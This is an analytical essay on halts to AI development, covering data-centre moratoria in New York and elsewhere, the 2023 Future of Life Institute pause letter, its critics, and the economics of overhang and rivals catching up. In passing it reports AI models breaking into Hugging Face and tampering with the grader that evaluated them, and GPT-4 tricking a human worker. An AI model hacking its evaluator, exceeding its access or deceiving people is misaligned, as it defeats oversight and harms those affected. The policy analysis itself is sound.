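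Towns can also act on their own. In June 2026 East Fishkill, in New York's Hudson Valley, adopted a three-year moratorium that blocked a proposed one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) site, possibly the largest in the state, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026). At least 15 states besides New York were considering a ban or moratorium by October. Texas paused some grid approvals for data centres in August 2026, with exemptions. Such a pause can delay a project that already has its building permits, although a developer with its own power plant may not need the grid.

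Some measures that politicians call moratoria do not stop construction. Arizona's, for example, only suspends new sales tax breaks for data centres for three years, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

The federal data centre bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would impose a halt until national safeguards exist, according to Ryan's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Congress would therefore have to pass one law to start the moratorium and another to end it. If Congress deadlocked after passing the first, the halt could continue indefinitely.

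### Why the stated grounds are power, water and cost

Sanders wants to stop construction partly because he thinks AI itself is dangerous, but state and local politicians usually give other reasons. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* reports that when Mills vetoed the Maine bill, its sponsor said Mills was putting electricity customers, the grid and the environment at risk. Josh Morgenthau, who owns a farm near East Fishkill, told WAMC that its aquifer had run dry before and he had trucked in water. He worried that a data centre would make shortages worse and raise his electricity bill.

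Such harms are local, and officials can measure them. In May 2026, developers were seeking nearly 12 gigawatts of grid connections for data centres in New York. In her order, Hochul states that ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for the grid upgrades this would require. States already control environmental permits and utilities, but their power over AI models is disputed, and Fortune (2026) reports that President Trump has warned them not to regulate the AI industry. A moratorium based on concerns about water and electricity is therefore probably easier to defend than one based on concerns about AI.

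New York voters supported Hochul's moratorium by two to one in an August poll by Siena University. But in an October poll by Quinnipiac University, only 2% of likely voters called data centres their most important issue in the governor's race, so the support may not be very strong.

The reasons for a halt affect which terms would satisfy its supporters. Hochul wants data centres to bring their own power or pay more for electricity, and her administration suggests that developers give local communities $1 million for each megawatt, or $50 million for a 50-megawatt site. A wealthy AI company could accept those terms and build, which would settle a dispute over bills but wouldn't address fears about the AI trained there.

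### How far a data centre halt could slow AI

A state moratorium probably slows AI very little. Developers can build elsewhere, as they did in Johor when Singapore halted new data centres, and the chips in existing data centres keep working. The size limits also allow large training runs. Ten thousand advanced AI chips could reach the compute threshold in the House version of Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill within weeks, yet they draw only about 15 megawatts, including their servers and cooling. A data centre of that size would be too small to be covered by either Hochul's order or the legislature's bill.

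The largest projects are more exposed to moratoria because few places have enough electricity and land for them. The gigawatt site near East Fishkill, for example, could have powered more than 600,000 such chips. If many states barred new data centres at once, developers would face delays and higher costs even if they eventually found a site.

The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would have a larger effect, because American developers could not escape it by moving to another state. They could still put newer chips into existing data centres, prioritise AI over other computing, train models with less compute, or build abroad. The shortage of computing power would therefore start small and grow as developers used up these options. The bill would also restrict computing for hospitals, scientists and ordinary users of AI, since the same data centres can train new models and run existing ones.

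### The cases compared

The table includes two proposals that have not taken effect, from Maine and the US Congress.

| Halt | Scope | Length | Main ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | Facial recognition by city departments | Ban, no end date | Errors and surveillance | In force, with amendments |
| California, 2020 | Facial recognition on police body cameras | Moratorium, three years | Privacy and errors | Lapsed in 2023 |
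| New Orleans, 2020 | Facial recognition by police | Ban, no end date | Privacy and errors | Partly lifted in 2022 |
| Virginia, 2021 | Facial recognition by local police | Ban unless the legislature authorises use | Privacy and errors | Use allowed under conditions from 2022 |
| EU, 2025 | Live biometric identification by police in public | Ban with exceptions | Fundamental rights | In force |
| Illinois, 2025 | AI therapy | Ban, no end date | Patient safety | In force |
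| California, 2026 | Chatbot toys for under-16s | Moratorium until 2031 | Child safety | Signed in September 2026 |
| New York, 2026 | Chatbot toys for ages 12 and under | Moratorium, five years | Child safety | Starts in February 2027 |
| China, 2026 | New robotaxi permits | De facto moratorium, about three months | Road safety | Permits resumed after a review |
| Singapore, 2019 | New data centres | De facto moratorium, about three years | Land and electricity | Reopened with efficiency rules |
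| Netherlands, 2022 | Very large new data centres | Moratorium, nine months | Land and electricity | Permanent limits on location |
| New York, 2026 | New data centres of 50 megawatts or more | Moratorium until the state sets standards | Cost, power and water | In force |
| Maine, 2026 | New data centres above 20 megawatts | Moratorium until November 2027 | Cost, power and environment | Vetoed |
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, 2026 | New AI data centres across the US | Moratorium until safeguards become law | Dangers of AI, among others | In committee |

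All the halts that took effect stop something an authority can identify fairly easily, such as a police search, a toy on sale or a building that needs a permit. None prevents a company from developing a more capable general-purpose model. The affected industries could usually carry on with most of their business. Toymakers can sell toys without chatbots, for instance, and Chinese robotaxi companies could keep most of their existing cars on the road.

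A halt's legal form is a poor guide to how long it will last. Virginia's ban had no end date but lasted only a year, while California's body camera moratorium ran for its full three years. Singapore and the Netherlands used their moratoria to prepare tighter rules for data centres, but California's legislature let its moratorium expire without replacing it with any rule, so police there could use the technology again.

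## What did the 2023 letter ask for, and how does its argument run?

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* concerned the development of general-purpose models, which those halts did not cover. The institute, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, dated the letter March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

### The request

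The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It exempted no country or company, so in effect it asked for a global pause.

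Under the letter's proposal, AI research in general could continue, including work to make existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. The Future of Life Institute added in an FAQ nine days after the letter's date that products already on the market could stay there, and that the request concerned only "a very small pool of actors". Developers with models weaker than GPT-4 could also keep training until they reached its level.

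Laboratories and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is very demanding for a technology whose developers cannot fully explain how it works. The institute cited a legal precedent, the OECD's AI Principles, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That test is much weaker, because it allows reasonable risks and does not require developers to prove anything.

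The letter set a minimum of six months for the pause but no condition for ending it. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) described the pause as lasting until laboratories had the protocols in place. The letter's terms would have let a laboratory resume after six months with the protocols unfinished, which the later description ruled out. The institute also conceded that governments might not manage everything it recommended within six months.

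The letter also lists governance measures for developers and policymakers to speed up. The policy brief made most of them more specific.

| Measure in the letter | What the policy brief recommended |
|---|---|
| Regulators dedicated to AI | National agencies that decide which systems need oversight, require impact assessments and can enforce them |
| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of compute | Access to large amounts of compute only after a risk assessment, and chips that alert regulators to unauthorised training runs |
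| Auditing and certification | Mandatory certification by outside auditors before high-risk systems go into use |
| Liability for harm | Strict liability (without proof of fault) for developers of general-purpose systems |
| Watermarking and proof of origin | Standards for identifying AI-made content, and watermarks inside models to trace leaks |
| Public money for safety research | At least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratory |
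| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No equivalent |

Governments could adopt any of these without a pause, and the institute offered them "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". It argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while slower institutions caught up.

### Who wrote it and who signed it

The institute's staff wrote the letter. They consulted AI experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

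Elon Musk was the most famous signatory. He had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute, so some people suspected him of trying to slow a competitor. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said Musk had no part in drafting the letter and called the suspicion "quite hilarious", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

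Other prominent signatories included Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed, as did three researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The institute's May 2023 list of leading names includes nobody who ran OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic, the companies with the most to lose from a pause.

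Some of the people behind the letter did not expect those companies to comply. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk said that June he had not thought anyone would agree to the pause. Tegmark later told the Guardian that he had not expected the letter to stop companies from working on more powerful models, according to a copy of the article in Benedetto. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had guessed in March that the people behind the letter probably meant it as "a conversation starter".

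Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported more than 1,100 signatures on March 29. Reuters counted more than 1,800 two days later. The institute claimed over 20,000 by mid-April and 27,565 on May 5. Its web page showed 33,705 in February 2026 but later only 31,810, so it has probably removed some names.

The early totals are unreliable because people could sign with names that were not their own. The letter spread on social media before the institute meant to publish it, with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates near the top of the list. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's leaders, said that both signatures were fake and that staff had removed them and tightened their checks. According to Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Altman's name then reappeared, followed by the rapper Ja Rule's. Other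 false signatures included those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter (The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*). The institute stopped displaying new signatures until it could check them, and said it had verified the names near the top directly.

Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that some genuine signatories also backed away from parts of the text. The institute replied that it had never expected all signatories to agree with every word.

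### The argument

The letter is an appeal and not a formal proof, but its reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. AI systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks.
2. Nobody, including the developers, can understand, predict or reliably control the most powerful systems.
3. Laboratories are racing one another, which prevents them from taking adequate care.
4. Unelected company leaders should not decide alone on risks to everyone.
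5. OpenAI itself had said that limits on the growth of compute might one day be needed.
6. Society has paused other potentially catastrophic technologies.

The letter concludes that all laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and that governments should make them stop if they do not do so voluntarily.

The conclusion depends mostly on the claims about control and competition. It also needs the signatories' rule that people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. If developers cannot control their systems, they cannot have that confidence. If competition keeps them from slowing down to gain it, no company will stop alone, so all of them have to stop together. Without competition, each laboratory could halt when its own work became dangerous. The claim about human-level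 ability matters because an uncontrollable system that can do little would not justify a moratorium.

The rule puts the burden of proof on developers. OpenAI had argued for nearly the opposite approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It proposed to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each, because it thought a gradual transition would be safer than a sudden one. It added that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. On this view, a pause would interrupt the learning that makes AI safe. The signatories would probably answer that laboratories already had GPT-4 to study and did not yet understand it.

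The company's remark about limits also comes from that OpenAI document, and it supports the letter less than it seems to. OpenAI wrote only that such limits might be important "at some point", and the signatories answered, "That point is now." But OpenAI was describing limits on how fast compute grows, whereas the signatories wanted no growth above GPT-4's level for six months. The quotation shows that the leading developer accepted limits in principle, but not that the danger had arrived.

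The claim about unelected leaders supports public oversight more directly than it supports a halt, because a legislature could consider the risks and decide to let training continue. People also disagreed about who should decide instead. Andrew Ng, who runs a company that builds AI applications, complained about governments pausing "emerging technologies they don't understand". Four critics, whose objections appear below, thought academics had no better claim to decide than executives, and wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as gig workers, artists and migrants.

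The letter's notes cite precedents for a halt, including human cloning and gain-of-function research. These show at most that a halt is possible, not that AI needs one.

### Speculative harms and present ones

The first paper in the letter's notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned in 2021 about the risks of ever-larger language models. The institute cited it to support the statement that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The four replied in a statement on the website of the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group that Gebru founded. They called such systems imaginary and said the harms that matter come from companies, which exploit workers, take other people's data, spread synthetic media and concentrate power. They also objected to treating AI development as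 "a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run".

Tegmark told Reuters that citing someone only meant "they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. This defence fails for the four, who rejected the sentence that cited them. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher cited in the letter's notes, complained that her work was about the AI already in use. She had argued that it could worsen risks such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. If she is right, a halt only on systems more powerful than GPT-4 misses part of the danger. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work was also cited, stood by the letter.

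Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the objection in more detail in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks, but thought the signatories had picked the wrong version of each:

- On misinformation, the letter has a warning about machines flooding the world with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that producing propaganda is easy and spreading it is hard. They were more worried about people trusting AI when it is wrong. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them.
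- On work, they did not expect AI to make all jobs obsolete. They expected it to move power from workers to companies, and pointed out that people who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour.
- On safety, they thought loss of control over civilisation was a distraction from security. Attackers could hijack chatbots connected to email or other software, and the models of 2023 were already vulnerable.

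They also accused the institute of helping the companies it criticised, by making their products seem far more powerful than they were.

The institute answered in its FAQ that work on present and future harms is "not mutually exclusive", and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. The four critics went too far in writing that the letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms". It includes measures on liability and watermarking, and the critics had themselves proposed watermarking in 2021.

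Narayanan and Kapoor were right, however, that a pause on new training does nothing about systems already in use. The institute's own FAQ cites a drug-discovery model that researchers turned to designing biochemical weapons, GPT-4 tricking a human worker into solving an online test for it, and a man who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. The pause would not have restricted any of these systems.

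Nobody offered much evidence that the letter would draw attention away from present harms. Italy issued its order against ChatGPT the same week, and several of the later halts on AI therapy, toys and robotaxis also concerned harms that had already occurred or seemed close. Some attention may still have shifted, but governments evidently kept regulating everyday uses.

This dispute rests on a disagreement about how much evidence should justify action. Hendrycks thought it sensible to plan for events that seem unlikely but would be devastating. In the FAQ, the institute's staff admitted they might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would come, but argued that the consequences would be profound if they were right. Critics who considered the whole scenario science fiction did not think this argument justified any halt.

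### What counts as more powerful than GPT-4?

At an MIT event that April, Altman complained mainly that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He also said that OpenAI, the company furthest ahead, was not training a new version of GPT-4, which would mean it had no training run to stop.

Altman agreed with "parts of the thrust" of the letter, Business Insider reported, and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it. That only partly answers the signatories, who wanted safety rules in place before training began. OpenAI's statement on limiting compute gave no date or threshold, so it was no more precise than the letter. Altman did not reject the danger itself, and in May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction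 from AI should be a global priority, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Unlike the pause letter, that statement included no requests to companies.

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and Kahn had noticed the same problem on the first day. A model might write better code than GPT-4 but worse legal documents, and the letter gives no way to decide whether such a model is more powerful.

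The institute answered in the FAQ with a threshold of training compute. In the policy brief, staff added that officials can measure compute fairly easily, and monitor it more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because few companies supply the necessary chips. This is workable, but the answer came after the letter and the institute did not propose a figure.

Choosing a threshold would have been awkward, because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4. The policy brief cites an outside estimate of about eight times as much as the next largest model, Google's Minerva. With the threshold at GPT-4's level, Google could have trained a model with up to about eight times Minerva's compute during the pause. A commenter in *FLI open letter*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, objected that only OpenAI would really have to stop at its frontier. Tegmark insisted that the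 campaign was "not about one company", which was probably true of its purpose, but its immediate effect on companies would still have been uneven.

A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. If developers found a way to get the same performance from a quarter of the compute, a company could use half of GPT-4's compute to train a model that would previously have taken twice GPT-4's compute. The model would be more powerful than GPT-4 but below the threshold. The institute conceded in its policy brief that better chips and algorithms would reduce the resources needed.

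Altman thought the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that developers would improve them in other ways, according to BigDATAwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023). Narayanan and Kapoor wrote at AI Snake Oil that new abilities were coming mainly from connecting models to other software. These points raise a further doubt about a compute threshold, though neither quite defeats the case for one. A threshold would still count the extra compute a developer used to train a model on more data without making it larger. But it would not count a company that connected an existing model to a bank account or a power station.

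Lawmakers have since adopted the institute's approach and supplied the missing number. Sanders and Casar would also have an official revise the number every year, which partly solves the problem of it becoming outdated. The letter was too vague to enforce as written, but drafters could fix that without giving up the idea of a pause.

### The premises after 2025 and 2026

In March 2023 the evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans was weak. The institute cited OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4 and a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that exams designed for people reveal little about how useful a model is at work. Results from late 2025 supported their objection. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described a test built from real computer-based projects in fields such as architecture and video game development.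 The best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5% of them, even though such systems scored highly on narrower tests.

That result is already old, and more recent evidence favours the signatories. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The company also says its agents can now complete well-defined research tasks under human direction. These are OpenAI's own figures, and a day of agent effort may produce less than a day of a researcher's. Still, systems are clearly closer to human ability at general tasks than GPT-4 was. The signatories were early but may have been right about the direction of progress.

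The claim about control has gained more support. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote of advanced AI that "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default", according to Fortune (2026). He added that one of the main tools companies use to check whether models follow users' intentions is becoming less effective. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A company gains little by announcing that it is becoming less able to see what its models are doing, though critics who think companies exaggerate the power of their products may still distrust such warnings.

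Narayanan and Kapoor were right to treat computer security as a serious risk. But they expected attackers to exploit weak chatbots, and wrote that the risk did not require more capable models. More capable models did make the risk worse. In the Hugging Face case, the models themselves carried out the attack, and Pachocki now describes them as superhuman at breaking into computer systems.

In 2023 the LessWrong commenter had asked for evidence of an "out-of-control race" between AI companies. The policy brief cited cuts to companies' ethics teams, but conceded that these were partly due to general layoffs in the technology industry. Better evidence came in July 2026, when people at leading AI companies asked Washington to support an international effort to build the means to "pace" development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they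 don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, according to Fortune (2026). They would have less need of that support if they could easily slow down alone. Pressure from investors may make slowing down harder, because OpenAI and Anthropic both expected to list on the stock market in 2026, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted.

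Competition also makes a pause harder to arrange, so people can accept this premise and still reject the conclusion. Pichai called the proposal "a collective action problem". Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, thought the proposal made no sense because the research would happen in China. The institute had replied that a public commitment by every laboratory would relieve the pressure on each of them, but that assumes somebody can get them all to commit. Pachocki wrote in 2026 that he expects and hopes for a voluntary slowdown. If companies slow down substantially on their own, the claim that competition prevents adequate care will look weaker.

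Company leaders no longer decide everything alone. The European Commission has powers over individual models, and the US Commerce Department has used its own powers against Anthropic. Both sets of powers mainly affect access to finished models, so companies still largely decide what to train.

The premise about OpenAI has become stronger too. Soon after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier. By 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for an international body to oversee development. But like OpenAI's original remark, these proposals would limit or supervise progress while still letting the companies train models more powerful than their last.

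## Would a six-month pause have reduced the risk?

Someone can accept every premise of the 2023 letter and still doubt that a six-month pause in training was a good idea. It would have helped only if people had used the time well and less careful developers had not used it to overtake those who paused. Progress might also have jumped once training resumed, and any delay postpones the good that better AI could do.

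For OpenAI, which said it was not yet training a successor to GPT-4, the pause might have amounted to much less than six months.

### What people would have done with the time

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the industry to slow down now, but he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment (whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn far more from today's models, so an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

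The AI researcher Nora Belrose had made a similar argument three years earlier in *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023). She treated the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020 as a kind of natural pause. Alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, so they worked mostly on theory, which she thought achieved little and sometimes misled the field. A pause would have limited them to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well".

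Her confidence in alignment now looks misplaced. She expected training to remove a model's hidden bad intentions because they would not help it score well. But Amodei writes that in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried to hack into the "grader" that evaluated them, and tampering with a grader can improve a score. The attack still supports the view she shares with Amodei, since GPT-4 was probably too weak to show researchers anything like it. However, testers had already got GPT-4 to trick a human worker, so there was something to study in 2023, and Amodei may be too dismissive of the models of that time.

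Most of the tasks in the letter did not require stronger models. A legislature can create a regulator, require audits or make developers liable regardless of what current models can do. Amodei himself says that slowing down would give the public more time to deliberate, and that was equally true in 2023.

However, six months is very little time for such work, as the Future of Life Institute conceded. A pause that began in March 2023 would have ended that September, but the European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A pause might have led lawmakers to act faster, or it might have made the problem seem less urgent.

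In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how the timing of a pause affects its value. In Gan's model, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous. An early pause has little downside because weak systems do little harm while everyone waits. But early research may be less productive, and its findings may not apply to later systems.

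The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of an irreversible loss of human control at 75% if developers go at full speed from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top experts at almost everything. Gan's worked example starts from this judgement and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance to 40%. With the same formula, a six-month pause lowers it to about 57%, or to about 66% if safety research is half as productive.

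These figures follow from the assumptions, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5% to 10%. The example also concerns a pause just before AI speeds up its own development, whereas lessons from GPT-4 would have had to stay useful for much longer.

### Six months or several decades

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an essay for Time on March 29, 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted a limit on the computing power used for training, to be lowered as algorithms improved, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

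He argues that a superhuman system with the wrong goals could kill everyone, so developers would have no chance to learn from a serious mistake and try again. They would therefore have to solve alignment first, which he thinks could take decades. A six-month halt would end long before then, although he conceded that it would be better than none.

Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI have since turned this into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that the nuclear industry guards against accidents hundreds of times less likely. They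 admit that their halt would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarianism.

The argument that decades are needed depends heavily on the claim that developers get only one try. Belrose expects progress to be gradual unless a pause disrupts it, which would let developers use well-tested models to help align slightly stronger ones. They could then correct mistakes as they go rather than having to solve everything in advance. If Yudkowsky is right, a short pause achieves almost nothing unless it leads to a longer one.

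Some defenders of a short pause hope it would make later reforms easier. The Future of Life Institute argued that a pause could "channel the political will" for slower reforms. A successful pause might also have shown each company that its competitors could keep such an agreement. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic defended a pause as a stop-gap that would make stronger international regulation possible. Belrose replied that supporters cannot assume such regulation would follow, and have to ask whether the pause would be worse than nothing if it did not.

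Few people seem to have wanted a six-month pause for its own sake. The organisers of a 2023 online debate on pausing AI, for which Belrose wrote her essay, could not find anyone to argue for the letter's version. One alternative was to wait until developers were about to build dangerous models, and then pause for as long as the leading developers could without losing their lead. Research would be most productive then, but people might not recognise the moment until it had passed.

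The political will to halt AI development may also come late. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because more capable systems will make the danger visible. If so, practice at pausing in 2023 would probably have mattered less than the evidence governments see later.

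Belrose opposes even a global pause that works, because she fears the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. Her objection applies more strongly to Yudkowsky's halt than to the six-month pause, which companies could have carried out voluntarily.

### Would progress have jumped afterwards?

Overhang is the unused hardware and know-how that accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Belrose points out that most proposals for a pause, including the 2023 letter, let companies continue improving chips. She expects the computing power that a given sum buys to keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, which would make it 16 times greater after a ten-year pause. Developers could then use all of that gain at once.

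She considers a sudden jump more dangerous than the same progress spread over several years, because researchers would have less time to notice bad behaviour and correct it. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubts governments would manage it. She concludes that a badly run pause would probably add more risk through overhang than the extra research would remove.

Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, or by a factor of √5 (about 2.2) every six months. Developers would forgo that growth during a six-month pause. If they later recover a share k of the lost growth, measured in months of normal progress, the lasting delay is 6(1 − k) months. The last column of the table assumes that any catching up takes another six months.

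| k | What developers do after the pause | Lasting delay | Growth in compute in the six months after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Resume at the old rate | 6 months | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | Recover half the lost growth | 3 months | 3.3 times |
| 1 | Catch up completely | None | 5 times |

If k is 1, developers fit a year's growth into the six months after the pause. Researchers would still have had six extra months with models at GPT-4's level, but less time with each of the stronger models that followed. If k is 0, progress does not jump after the pause. Opponents of a pause therefore cannot claim that it would cause both a full jump in progress and a full six months of lost benefits.

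Better chips would have contributed little to a jump after only six months. At the rate Belrose gives, chips improve by about 15% in that time, while total compute in the example more than doubles. The rest of the growth comes mainly from using more chips or running them for longer, so k depends largely on whether companies keep buying chips during the pause. They probably would if they expected to resume in six months.

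There is little historical evidence for complete catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of overhang. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. Jet engines became much more powerful during that time, but the military got them first. Once someone put one in a record-breaking car, speeds rose very quickly for two years, though they did not quite return to the earlier trend.

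AI Impacts suggests several reasons catch-up is rare. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other restrictions, and investors and skilled workers move to other fields. Chipmakers that lose their AI customers may also improve their products more slowly. These reasons would matter a great deal in a ten-year ban, but much less in a six-month pause with a known end date.

Developers might not catch up completely even after a short pause, because they learn from each training run. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a very large run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A pause also delays the money and faster research that new models bring.

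Know-how can build up too, and researchers disagree about how far limits on compute would prevent that. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* and two other papers of 2025 show the range:

- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports a low k. It presents evidence that efficiency gains depend on the scale of training, in which case limits on compute may slow the discovery of better algorithms substantially.
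- *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains a model in which better algorithms come from experiments that need compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete.
- *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points towards a high k, because its analysis suggests that only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

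The pause proposed in 2023 would have let laboratories run as many smaller experiments as they liked. After a six-month pause, they would therefore probably have made up more than half of the lost time, but not all of it, leaving a lasting delay of less than three months. This estimate is a judgement. AI Impacts also places the answer somewhere between no catch-up and full catch-up, but does not say where.

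Developers could also spend the extra compute on safety. In Gan's model, a laboratory's compute doubles every six months and half of it normally goes into making models more capable. After waiting six months, the laboratory could follow its original schedule with only a quarter of its compute and use the rest for safety research. A rule or an agreement would have to stop the laboratory from using the surplus to go faster.

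### Would rivals have caught up?

The Future of Life Institute claimed that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" Whether that matters depends on which developers pause. If all of them stop at GPT-4's level, weaker developers can reach that level but not pass it, whereas in a partial pause, those who stop lose ground every month to those who continue.

Bill Gates objected in April 2023 that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem. The letter was addressed to all laboratories, so his objection applies only if some would have ignored it.

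The institute's claim was probably right for 2023. Google, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, did not announce a model that it said beat GPT-4 on most tests until December, almost nine months after GPT-4's release. Chinese companies were further behind.

The margin has since shrunk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best downloadable models were about three months behind the frontier on average. It has also estimated that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer would take a couple of years if China paused too.

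Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. One possible reason for the difference is that followers learn from the leader's models and would slow down without new ones to copy.

If a rival kept its normal speed, a six-month American pause would cut a seven-month lead to one month and turn a four-month lead into a two-month deficit. The institute's claim may therefore no longer hold for a pause by the United States alone, though it still holds for a pause by both countries if the estimate of a couple of years is roughly right.

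Losing a lead may also be a bigger setback now. Under steady progress, a laboratory that is a year behind stays about a year behind, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, the first laboratory to get there could gain the equivalent of many years. This complicates Amodei's preference for a late pause. Researchers can learn more from a late pause, but anyone who pauses without their rivals also risks falling further behind.

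Belrose expects that if only some countries paused, the researchers who care least about safety would go to work for laboratories elsewhere, which they could do remotely. Other governments would probably invest more in AI to take advantage of the pause. As their countries caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to resume all at once, making a sudden jump in AI capabilities more likely.

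### The cost of waiting

Andrew Ng called the six-month moratorium a terrible idea because better models would help people in fields such as education and health care. Yann LeCun, who joined him for a public discussion in April 2023, was willing to regulate products that reach the public but not research, because he thought research would produce the knowledge needed to make AI safer.

The proposed pause would have done less harm than these objections suggest, because existing products and most research could have continued. LeCun's distinction also looks weaker after the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's models carried out during testing. But models better than GPT-4 would probably have arrived later, and some people would have been worse off because of the delay.

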